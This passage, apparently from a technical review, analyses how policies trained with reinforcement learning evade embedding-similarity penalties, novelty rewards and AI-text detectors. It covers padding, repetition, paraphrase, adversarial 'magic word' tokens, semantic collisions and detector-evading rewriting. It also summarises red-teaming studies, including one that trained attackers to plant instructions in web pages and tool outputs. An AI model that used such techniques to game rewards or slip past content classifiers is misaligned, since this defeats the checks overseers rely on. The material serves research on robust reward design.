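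A similarity penalty applies to text with high similarity scores, so here the same error penalizes text that the designer may want to allow. A summary reporting that the mayor did *not* take money from the builder would receive nearly the same penalty as one alleging that the mayor did. This lowers the policy's reward for an accurate denial, so rewording the allegation becomes relatively more rewarding.

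Classifiers can make similar mistakes. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) reports that a sentiment model mostly kept its prediction when the word order changed, as it should, but often still classified a review as positive after "not" was inserted.

Part of the problem is that an encoder processes each text alone. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) used pairs in the style of PAWS, a test set whose paired sentences share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. Models that processed both sentences together contained much better information about whether the meanings matched than separate embeddings did. Training the separate-embedding methods on 49,000 pairs didn't close the gap.

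Processing both texts together doesn't reliably fix the problem, though. Frias replaced the cosine with an entailment model of this kind. On one set of edits its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked a faithful rewrite above a meaning-changing one 83% of the time. On a set written separately its AUC was 0.53, about the same as guessing. That set had only 40 pairs, so the estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to rely on an entailment score that nobody has checked on the kind of text the policy produces. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries another approach, training encoders further on synthetic examples of negation and hedging.

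### Low scores for the same meaning

Ordinary rewriting does little to evade an embedding-similarity penalty. With all five encoders in the Wikipedia comparison, the average simplified version had moved only 14% to 16% of the way from the cosine for identical text, which is 1, to the cosine for unrelated text. But simplified encyclopaedia text usually keeps the names and many of the original words.

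Encoders do much worse when a paraphrase shares few words with the original. In the *Sentence Smith* tests, Li and colleagues combined two accuracy measures into a score with a maximum of 1. With true paraphrases from PAWS, which reuse most of the original words, 20 of the 29 encoders scored above 0.9. With ChatGPT's paraphrases, which reuse far fewer, the best encoder scored 0.80 and the worst 0.34.

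*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tests whether embedding similarity depends more on opinion or on wording. For each of 875 statements of opinion, a language model wrote one version with the same opinion in different words and one with the opposite opinion in the same words. The version with the same opinion had the higher embedding similarity to the original in 48% of cases with sentence-T5-XL, 27% with e5-large-v2 and 6% with BGE-large. Guessing would give 50%. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar bias towards shared words inside language models, which is weaker in their later layers.

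Some encoders' embeddings capture meaning as well as wording. Frias built a small test in which every sentence had four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and many or few shared words. When the number of shared words was roughly equal, the two best encoders distinguished complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, while the encoder in the audited filter performed at chance.

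The best threshold depended on the wording, which is a harder problem for a penalty. It differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26, between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few. If the designer sets the threshold using close rewordings of the allegation, a looser rewording can score below it and avoid the penalty. A threshold low enough to catch the looser rewording would also penalise many sentences with similar wording but a different meaning. Frias had only ten pairs for each combination, all from one project and labelled by one person, so the difference may be larger or smaller in other texts.

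Paraphrases can also score low when nobody is trying to lower their similarity. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), two language models reworded mathematical statements. The rewordings typically had a cosine similarity of 0.62 to 0.78 with the originals, so most would have fallen below a threshold of 0.8. But the paper treats those scores as evidence that the meaning was preserved, so some of the rewordings may have been unfaithful.

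Tests of newer encoders mostly report performance on whole tasks instead of cosine similarities. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reworded the texts in 19 English datasets and averaged the results of three encoders, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. The average score fell from 70.5 to between 64.6 and 68.1, depending on the kind of rewording and the model that did it. A larger encoder may not help much, since *PTEB* (2025) found similar losses from paraphrasing across three sizes of Qwen3 encoder, with the smallest loss in the smallest model. An encoder with a modest average loss could still make large errors on particular sentences, and a policy needs only a few paraphrases that avoid the penalty.

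### Deliberate searches for errors

Directed search finds far worse errors than ordinary paraphrasing does. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for "semantic collisions", unrelated texts that a model scores as similar to a given sentence. They had full access to the model, and their method uses its gradients. The method treats each word position as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusts the mixtures to raise the score, and then selects actual words, repeating these steps until the score stops improving. They removed words connected with the target sentence from the vocabulary to keep the result unrelated.

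They attacked two paraphrase classifiers with 1,000 sentences each, and about 97% of the collisions, most of them gibberish, passed as paraphrases. When the search also had to produce fluent text, the success rate was 99% on news sentences and 89% on questions from the website Quora. Both classifiers processed the two texts together, but the method also worked on a system that chooses a reply in a conversation by comparing separate embeddings. Gibberish collisions ranked first in that system more than 99% of the time.

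A collision has a high score but an unrelated meaning, so it doesn't help a policy avoid a similarity penalty. Liang and colleagues looked for tokens that raise or lower similarity. These "universal magic words" are single tokens that shift the embedding of almost any text when appended to it, sometimes several times. With the four purpose-built encoders in the table above, the most effective tokens lowered the similarity between a text and its simplified version by 0.07 to 0.14. That would be enough to get under a high threshold, but the scores stayed well above those of unrelated texts. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.34.

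This is an extreme form of padding. It also worked on classifiers that Liang and colleagues had trained to recognise harmful text from its embedding. With sentence-t5-base as the encoder, the added words reduced the classifiers' performance to close to chance. Subtracting the average embedding from every text's embedding and rescaling restored most of the lost performance, and slightly improved performance on normal text.

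Chen, Wang and colleagues found 868 tokens with a related effect in 40 encoders from 14 model families (*Sticking to the Mean*, 2025). Repeating one of these tokens in a sentence pulls the sentence's similarity with others towards the encoder's average, which is about 0.8 for sentence-t5-base. Repeating one in a near-copy of banned text should therefore make the copy less similar to that text. But the systematic search covered only sentence pairs that started below the average, where the tokens raise similarity.

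The two lines of work differ on how useful a held-out scorer seems. Song and colleagues tried their gibberish news collisions on other models. About 65% still worked on a BERT model retrained from the same starting point, but none worked on a classifier built from RoBERTa, a separately pretrained model. Some of the magic words transferred better. Liang and colleagues tested words found with two small encoders on a harmful-prompt classifier that used the much larger gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, and the classifier's AUC fell from 0.86 to between 0.59 and 0.81. So even an encoder from another family can share some of the training scorer's faults.

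### What happened when thresholds matched human judgement

Many successful attacks on classifiers change the meaning of the text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two methods that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Human judges rated how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree", and the averages for the two methods were 3.28 and 2.70. In one example, the attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike".

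Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for one of the attacks. Each replacement word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the word it replaced, and the whole text a similarity of at least 0.98 with the original. They also changed the sentence encoder and added a grammar checker. The judges now agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The attack's success rate against BERT classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets of reviews and entailment problems.

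The limit on single words mattered most. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, compared with 23% to 45% without the sentence limit. The grammar checker made almost no difference. (The right cut-off depends on the measure: *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) settled on 0.95 for its own similarity metric.)

This is good evidence that swapping a few close synonyms rarely fools a classifier, but it's much weaker evidence that classifiers resist paraphrase, because a cosine limit of 0.98 probably excludes most complete rewrites. The average simplified Wikipedia text would have fallen below that limit with every encoder in the table, although those encoders differ from the one Morris and colleagues used. A language model can rewrite whole sentences, and Morris and colleagues left that kind of attack for later work.

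### Why a better encoder would change the evasion

If an encoder's output depended only on meaning, every faithful paraphrase of the allegation would score the same as the allegation. The policy could then lower the penalty only by changing the meaning or by finding inputs that the encoder handles badly, such as the odd tokens above. Such an encoder is difficult to build because its output would have to stay the same when a paraphrase replaces nearly every word, but change substantially when a single "not" reverses the meaning.

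A better encoder could also push the policy towards vagueness. "Questions remain about the mayor and the builder" is a weaker claim than the allegation, so it should get a lower similarity score, but many readers would still infer the allegation. Hedging alone doesn't seem to work against current encoders. In Frias's audit, weakening "must" to "should" usually left the cosine higher than a faithful rewrite did, so the policy would have to change other words too.

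None of these tests shows whether a policy would find the errors during training. Song and colleagues could follow the scorer's gradients, and the simplest search by Liang and colleagues tried all 32,100 tokens in an encoder's vocabulary. A policy trained with GRPO can do neither, and it is unlikely to sample a rare token repeated ten times.

However, average similarity scores for ordinary rewordings probably understate the risk, because training favours the lowest-scoring ones. With the nomic encoder, simplified Wikipedia texts had an average score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so a rewrite two standard deviations below the average would score 0.72. Some of that spread comes from differences between source texts, and it is unclear how far a policy could lower the score by rewording a single allegation. The tests also had no task reward, so a low-scoring rewording might be a poor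 summary.

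## Training with penalties for resembling other outputs

The controlled experiments that come closest to testing whether a policy finds an encoder's errors during training use novelty rewards, which penalise similarity to the policy's other outputs. Policies can earn some of these rewards through repetition, rewording or padding.

Several of these experiments concern automated red teaming, in which one language model learns to write prompts that provoke bad answers from another. An attacker trained only for success tends to find a prompt that works and keep using it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) therefore added a reward for novelty in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They used PPO to train the attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. The reward combined a classifier's toxicity score for the target's answer with a KL penalty, a bonus for randomness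 and two novelty terms. One novelty term fell when a prompt shared word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other fell as the prompt's cosine similarity to all the prompts written so far in training increased.

When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the attacker trained with novelty terms drew about as many toxic responses as one trained without them, and its prompts were much more diverse. Against models tuned to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic responses. A stronger KL penalty increased diversity but made the attacks less effective, and a higher sampling temperature increased diversity less than the novelty terms did.

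Hong and colleagues measured diversity with the same two kinds of score they rewarded, so the gains don't show how the prompts changed. In one of their comparisons, rewarding new word sequences alone also raised embedding diversity. The new words may have brought new subjects, but the encoder may also have reacted to the wording itself.

The attacker also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to avoid toxic answers, to give answers that the classifier labeled toxic. At least some of those labels were wrong. In one published example, the classifier assigned a 94% probability of toxicity to a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor.

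### Why repeating an outlier costs so little

The cosine term gets weaker as training goes on. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, showed this by treating it as an average over the history. (Hong and colleagues print it as a sum, which would make the whole term grow with the number of prompts.) Suppose the policy has written $t$ texts, and the next one, $x_t$, has an average cosine of $m$ with them. Its novelty reward is

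$$B(x_t) = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\cos(x_t, x_i) = -m$$

The policy then writes almost the same text again. This repeat has a cosine of $1-\varepsilon$ with $x_t$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and practically the same cosines as $x_t$ with all the older texts. Those older cosines add up to $tm$, and there are now $t+1$ texts to average over:

$$B(x_{t+1}) = -\frac{tm + 1 - \varepsilon}{t+1}$$

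Subtracting the first reward from the second gives the effect of repeating:

$$\Delta = B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t) = \frac{m - 1 + \varepsilon}{t+1}$$

Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, the change has these limits:

$$\frac{\varepsilon - 2}{t+1} \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{t+1}$$

Repeating a text therefore lowers its reward by at most about $2/(t+1)$, or 0.002 when $t$ is 1,000, and only if its embedding points the opposite way from all earlier ones. An outlier with an average cosine of 0.1 loses only 0.0009. Each of Zhao and colleagues' main runs generated 512,000 prompts, which lowers the limit to about 0.000004 by the end of a run. Once the policy has found a text unlike its history, it can keep repeating that text with almost no loss of reward, so it doesn't need to paraphrase.

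For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity with many texts equals the dot product with the average of their embeddings. The penalty therefore compares each new text with a single point, and the policy can reduce it by moving away from that point in one direction. Zhao and colleagues' plots of the embeddings fit this account, since runs with the original reward moved mostly in one direction, while runs with their revised reward covered the space more evenly.

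The revised reward averages the cosines with only the 16 nearest earlier texts. Suppose an outlier has a cosine of 0.4 with each of its 16 nearest neighbours, so its reward is −0.4. When the policy repeats it, the outlier itself becomes one of the neighbours and pushes out an old one:

$$-\frac{1 + 15 \times 0.4}{16} \approx -0.44$$

Once the history contains eight copies, the next copy gets a reward of −0.70. With 16 copies, every neighbour is a copy and the reward is close to its minimum of −1. The reward falls just as quickly with a history of 500,000 texts as with one of 1,000.

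The experimental support is weaker than the mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also stopped paying extra for toxicity above a threshold, so their overall comparison with the older method mixes two changes. One ablation changed only the set of texts used for comparison, with attacks succeeding about 69% of the time either way:

| Measure of diversity | 16 nearest texts | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
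| Average cosine distance | 0.391 | 0.411 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| Vendi score from word sequences | 0.964 | 0.896 |

Comparing with the whole history gave a slightly higher average distance, which is what that version rewards. The embedding-based Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains, differed by less than the uncertainty across three runs. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 encoder supplied both the reward and the embedding measurements, so an error it makes consistently would count as diversity in both.

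The nearest-neighbour rule also penalizes paraphrases less than copies. If a policy can find 16 rewordings of one prompt whose cos similarities with each other are only 0.6, the reward falls to −0.6, rather than the −1 it would reach with exact copies. The rewordings that the encoder rates as least similar still get the highest reward.

A later system, *TriPlay-RL* (2026), compares each attack with a pool of earlier successful ones and uses a curve that penalises high similarity more heavily. But it applies that curve to the average similarity across the whole pool, so the dilution should return as the pool grows.

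A penalty based on average similarity to a list of banned texts wouldn't weaken during training, because the list has a fixed length, but it could be weak from the start. If an output nearly copies one banned text and has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with 999 others, its average is about 0.101, hardly higher than the average for a text that resembles none of them. Comparing each output with its closest match on the list avoids this.

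### Rewarding answers for spreading out

Comparing answers in pairs has a different weakness, which Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to fix in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization, samples a group of answers, embeds them and fills a matrix $L$ with the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings. It then rewards the group according to the determinant of $L$.

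For two answers whose embeddings have cosine $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$, the squared area of the parallelogram that the embeddings form. For three answers, it is the squared volume of the slanted box that their embeddings form. The area is zero if both embeddings point the same way, and the volume is zero if all three lie in one plane. A group therefore scores well only if each embedding adds a direction that the others don't cover.

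Suppose a model gives four answers to a request for a city to visit, and the distance between two answers is one minus their cosine similarity. In one group of answers, two cities appear twice each, and the cosine between the two cities is 0.2. Four of the six pairs have a distance of 0.8 and two have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.53. In another group, all four cities are different and the cosine between any two is 0.5, so the average distance is 0.50. A reward for average distance is therefore higher for the group with two cities. The determinant of the matrix of cosines is 0 for that group and 0.31 for the group with four.

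The actual reward uses $\log\det(L + I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, because the logarithm of a determinant near zero would be hugely negative. Four cities still score higher than two (2.47 against 2.18). Adding only a tenth of the usual amount of the identity matrix raised the share of distinct four-word sequences in answers to general instructions from 0.69 to 0.96, but lowered the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

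Chen and colleagues then trained models to recommend a city and give a reason, and sampled each one 100 times:

| Reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only (plain GRPO) | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

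With the pairwise reward, two cities accounted for 85 of the answers, as expected from the geometry. With the determinant reward, the model named 11 cities, but three of them accounted for 86 of the answers.

This test is useful because counting cities measures content without an encoder. Under both diversity rewards, the policy changed the city, although it could have kept recommending Tokyo and varied only the reasons. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) found a similar result after training Qwen3-8B under six numbered roles. It rewarded each answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five, so two identical answers both received no diversity reward. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training.

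In both tests, the policy lost little by changing the content, because many cities and many shades are good answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that require the banned content.

### Padding and other cheap ways to be different

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) saw padding during training in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker made several attempts at a goal in a row, and the reward for each later attempt was higher when its embedding was less similar to that of the closest earlier attempt. The team found that attackers could easily raise this reward by adding arbitrary text.

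Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty and multiplied the parts of the reward together:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second factor rewards the first attempt for resembling an example attack, and the third applies only to later attempts. Because the factors are multiplied, a failed attack gets almost no reward however unusual it is, whereas in a sum, high diversity could make up for the failure. But the length factor never falls below 0.5, so padding could still increase the reward if it more than doubled the diversity factor. Beutel and colleagues don't report how often the attackers padded before or after the change.

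Diversity Quality Optimization produced clearer examples on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When the task reward checked only the final answer, the policy learned to answer correctly and then add random text. One response gave the correct answer, that Gretchen had 110 coins, and then began a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

An invented example shows why this can raise the reward. Suppose two correct solutions have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and a diversity term of 1.13. The model then adds an equal amount of unrelated filler to each, with embeddings at right angles to everything else. If the encoder averages the two parts, the cosine similarity between the responses halves to about 0.48 and the diversity term rises to 1.33. The filler carries no penalty because the checker has already accepted both answers.

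Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt, which random filler should lower. The policy switched to filler superficially related to the prompt. After solving a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented and solved another about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. The safeguard was also a similarity score, and reusing the name from the prompt apparently kept it high enough.

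The padding disappeared when a reward model graded the whole response instead of only the final answer. The resulting model solved 76.3% of problems on a single attempt, about the same as plain GRPO's 76.8%. Given ten attempts, it solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues give examples of the padding but don't say how common it was.

Another way to look different is to be wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested this with a method called DIVER. It doesn't use embeddings. One version rewards a solution for sharing few word sequences with the others in its group, and another for containing equations that the others lack. They compared four rules for paying the bonus:

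| Which solutions earn the bonus | What happened |
|---|---|
| Correct ones only | Length stayed under control and accuracy held up |
| All | Length exploded and accuracy fell |
| Wrong ones only | Length exploded and accuracy fell |
| All, with a length penalty | Length stayed under control but accuracy was poor |

Length was only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues point out that on hard problems, a model can earn reward for diversity much more easily than for correctness. A length penalty removes one easy way to earn the diversity reward, but a short wrong answer can still differ from the other answers.

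DIVER therefore gives the bonus only to correct solutions. This can't fully prevent padding, because the padded GSM8K responses were also correct. DIVER also caps the bonus and reduces its weight during training, which may explain why its solutions weren't padded in the same way. Hu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rank solutions from several training methods by completeness, consistency, relevance and efficiency. It ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases, which suggests they contained little filler.

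Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but it is hard to see how the proof could apply to their runs. Summed over a whole response, their bonus is proportional to the diversity of the final text, which can change which response earns the highest reward. Despite the proof, the runs that gave the bonus to every solution ended with worse accuracy.

Newer methods combine several of these safeguards. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives its diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold, which it sets for each prompt using a reward model's scores for five answers from the original model. It also penalizes excessive length, stray formatting and answers in the wrong language. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* trains a policy to rewrite training examples. It bases each valid rewrite's diversity reward only on how much that rewrite adds to the group's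 diversity. If fewer than two rewrites are valid, none receives a diversity reward.

### Evidence of rewording

These experiments mostly measured diversity with embeddings or word overlap, without a separate check on meaning, so they can't distinguish a new idea from an old one in new words.

The OpenAI study has the most relevant numbers. In its jailbreak task, attackers tried to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attempts per goal. The table gives averages over three training runs for each trained method. Both diversity columns are calculated from cosine similarity, and higher values mean more diverse attacks.

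| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Goal-specific grading and similarity to an example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
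| The same, with that reward limited to style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The curiosity reward raised diversity to 0.08, four times the level reached by training for success alone but a third of the untrained attacker's. Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". That could be paraphrase evasion, but the low diversity score means the attacks were also fairly similar by the encoder's measure. The success rate was unstable, averaging 0.69 with an uncertainty of 0.42.

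The sample attacks that Zhao and colleagues published from their own curiosity runs suggest another explanation. Many are questions about whether some group of people has some vice, with a different group each time. Others contain invented compounds such as "mosquitoflykiller". Changing the group changes the content but keeps the template, and the invented words look more like noise than paraphrase.

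Beutel and colleagues, in the last row of the table, deliberately rewarded changes of style. They had noticed that attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical newspaper article, and they wanted an attacker that would keep the goal and change the approach. This is close to the behavior that the designer of a content penalty wants to avoid.

To reward this, they took the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch and removed from each attack's embedding the part that lies in the space those goals span. If the goals all lay along the first of three axes, an attack at (2, 1, 2) would become (0, 1, 2). With $P$ as the projection onto that space and $\phi(p)$ as the embedding of attack $p$, the reward for the attempt $p_T$ is

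$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - P\phi(p), \qquad R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Style diversity rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on the jailbreak task, but the attackers didn't keep the content constant. The success rates in the table count any unsafe answer. In a separate check, only 3% of attacks in the last two rows produced an answer that met the specific goal.

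The study's other task comes closer to holding the goal fixed. There the attacker hid instructions in a web page or a tool's output, for instance to make the target urge the user to exercise daily. The success reward depended only on whether the target did that specific thing:

| Method | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.02 |
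| Goal-specific grading and similarity to an example | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| The same, with that reward limited to style | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The attacker trained for style achieved the goal in about a third of its attempts, and its wording varied more than that of the other trained attackers. Attackers trained with either diversity reward also became more varied from one attempt to the next, while the others didn't. This is reasonable evidence that a policy can learn to vary its wording while pursuing one purpose. But the differences between the trained attackers are small compared with the variation between runs, and two attacks with the same purpose can differ in meaning. The untrained attacker also had more style diversity than any of the trained ones, so training seems to have preserved some existing variety, and the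 results don't show that the policy discovered paraphrases with unusually low similarity scores.

Switching languages would be a purer case of evading the penalty without changing the meaning. A translation can keep the whole meaning while replacing almost every word, and an encoder trained mainly on English might place it far from the original. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists language switching among the forms of reward hacking its safeguards are meant to prevent. A designer who penalises similarity to banned content would need the same safeguard, or an encoder that matches meanings across languages.

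Padding is the best-documented evasion in these experiments. Repetition has a clear mathematical explanation and some support from plots. Paraphrase evasion is plausible but unconfirmed. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against it, because few researchers looked for it and policies had easier ways to earn the reward.

*RebuttalAgent* (2026) does compare outputs with fixed texts. It trains a model to answer reviewers of academic papers and rewards replies that differ in meaning from a prepared set of generic ones. The replies were richer and more varied than those of a model trained without this reward, which were repetitive and followed a template. The evidence for this consists of sample outputs. The problem was also largely the generic wording, so a reply that made the same points in new words would have counted as an improvement.

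## Training against detectors of AI-written text

Experiments with AI-text detectors come closer to testing paraphrase, because in most of them the policy has to rewrite a fixed source text, and researchers can check whether the rewrite keeps its meaning. The classifier penalty is the detector's estimate of how likely it is that a machine wrote the text. The experiments don't ban anything in the source text, and some reward the policy for staying close to it.

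Detectors mostly respond to style. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, use language models to measure how predictable the wording is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable.

### Early runs with only a detector as the reward

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue the first few words of web pages. The model wrote two continuations of each opening, and they trained it to favour the one a detector rated more human. Their method, direct preference optimization, targets the same KL-regularised optimum as the reinforcement learning described earlier. Training lowered the AUC of a RoBERTa-based detector from 0.84 to 0.62 with a moderate KL penalty and to 0.28 with a weak one. An AUC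 of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

These policies had no source text to preserve, so they could evade the detector by writing about something else or by writing badly. With a weak KL penalty, a policy trained against the commercial detector GPTZero lowered the detector's AUC to 0.06, but one of its samples is a nonsensical account of two British battalions falling foul of Zener cards, which are used to test telepathy. With a stronger KL penalty, quality fell only modestly. People who compared 182 pairs of texts preferred the original model's version 61% of the time to the version from a policy trained against Originality.ai, another commercial detector.

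David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained six copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite text, each against a different detector, and rewarded only evasion. Each copy got at least 92% of 300 machine-written texts past its own detector. Part of that success came from selection, since the system wrote eight rewrites of each passage and kept the one with the lowest average detector score. The median cosine similarity to the source, measured with a small E5 sentence encoder, was above 0.94 for every copy, but David and Gervais noticed that the meaning sometimes shifted, especially in technical text.

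Rewarding only evasion can also make the writing simpler. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote texts from prompts. Without a KL penalty, the model repeated the same tokens. With a small penalty, 59% of its texts passed the detector used in training on the first attempt, and 98.5% passed within ten attempts. These texts were about a third shorter than the original model's, used a less varied vocabulary and repeated three-word sequences more than twice as often.

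### Evasion at the cost of meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, added a reward for keeping the meaning. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 machine-written texts. Its reward for rewriting a source $x$ as $y$ was

$$R(x,y) = D(y) + 0.1\,\cos\big(\text{E5}(x), \text{E5}(y)\big)$$

where $D(y)$ rises as two detectors become less confident that a machine wrote the text. One was a RoBERTa classifier and the other was Fast-DetectGPT.

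The similarity reward was even weaker than the factor of 0.1 suggests. Ranganath and Ramesh rescaled the detector part of the reward so that one unit equalled one standard deviation of its recent values, but they did not rescale the cosine, and the cosines of ordinary rewrites differ by only a few hundredths. A rewrite whose cosine falls from 0.97 to 0.90 loses 0.007 of reward, and an improvement of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation on the detectors makes up for that. Even unrelated text, which has an average cosine of 0.69 with one E5 encoder, would lose only about 0.03.

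To test the trained policy, Ranganath and Ramesh set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of 15,310 human-written texts. They counted how many of 14,656 machine-written texts each detector caught at that threshold. They did not use Binoculars or the MAGE detector, a classifier released with the MAGE benchmark, in training. For the plain paraphrases, they prompted the original Qwen3 model to reword the texts.

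| Detector | Role | Original text | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | In the reward | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | In the reward | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Held out | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | Held out | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The MAGE detector caught only 8.9% of the rewrites at the strict threshold, but it still usually scored them as more machine-like than human text (AUC 0.89). At a looser threshold, which wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 27% of the rewrites.

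The policy had not simply learned to paraphrase well, however:

| Measure | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|
| E5 similarity to the source | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| Entailment score | 0.967 | 0.316 |
| Similarity rated by a language model (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 2.64 |
| Writing quality rated by a language model (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 2.51 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 25 | 149 |

Ranganath and Ramesh computed the entailment score in both directions and took the lower value, so a rewrite that adds or omits something important scores low. The average score was about two thirds lower than for plain paraphrases, whereas E5 similarity was only 7% lower, so the embedding score greatly understated the semantic drift. A cosine of 0.901 is much less reassuring than it sounds, because E5 may give unrelated texts about 0.7.

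An entailment model might also give low scores to text that is merely strange. A partial check comes from a comparison attack that replaced some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which leaves the meaning intact. The resulting text had a perplexity of 146, almost as high as StealthRL's, but its entailment score was 0.847, so strangeness alone probably doesn't explain StealthRL's 0.316. The similarity ratings are weaker evidence, because the judge gave the lookalike text only 2.92.

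The drift weakens the claim that paraphrasing defeated the detectors, because many of the texts that passed no longer meant the same thing as the source. Some genuine paraphrases probably passed too. If most entailment scores are close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.316 means that about three in ten rewrites kept the meaning. No detector caught more than 9% of all rewrites, so each detector must have missed most of those three in ten. The examples printed in the paper are readable and mostly faithful, which seems unusual for this policy given the averages.

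A smaller test suggests that milder training might keep more of the meaning. On 1,000 machine-written texts, a policy with the same reward weights produced rewrites with an E5 similarity of 0.973 and a quality rating of 4.10. RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars detected an average of 5% of these rewrites. In the full test, they detected 14% of the plain paraphrases and 0.2% of StealthRL's rewrites. Ranganath and Ramesh say that results from the two tests aren't directly comparable, but that doesn't explain such a large difference in quality. If the policy in the smaller test was at an earlier stage of training, gaining the last few percentage points of evasion greatly reduced quality. The smaller test didn't measure entailment, though, so its rewrites may also have changed the meaning.

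Changing the weight of the similarity reward made little difference. In a set of short runs, average E5 similarity was 0.978 with no similarity reward, 0.970 with a weight of 0.1, 0.968 with a weight of 0.3 and 0.964 when similarity was the only reward. Similarity fell slightly as the weight increased, when the reward should have raised it, so the differences are probably noise. These runs provide no evidence that the similarity reward was preserving the meaning.

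### Requiring a minimum similarity

*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents DEPO, a method that maximises evasion while requiring an average BERTScore similarity of at least 0.85 between source and rewrite.

BERTScore, one of the two measures that Kassem used, compares texts token by token. A language model gives every token a vector that depends on its context. Each token in the rewrite is then paired with the most similar token in the source, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Pairing each source token with its best match in the rewrite gives the recall. For a source with token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a rewrite with vectors $y_1,\dots,y_n$, all of length 1,

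$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i\, x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j\, x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

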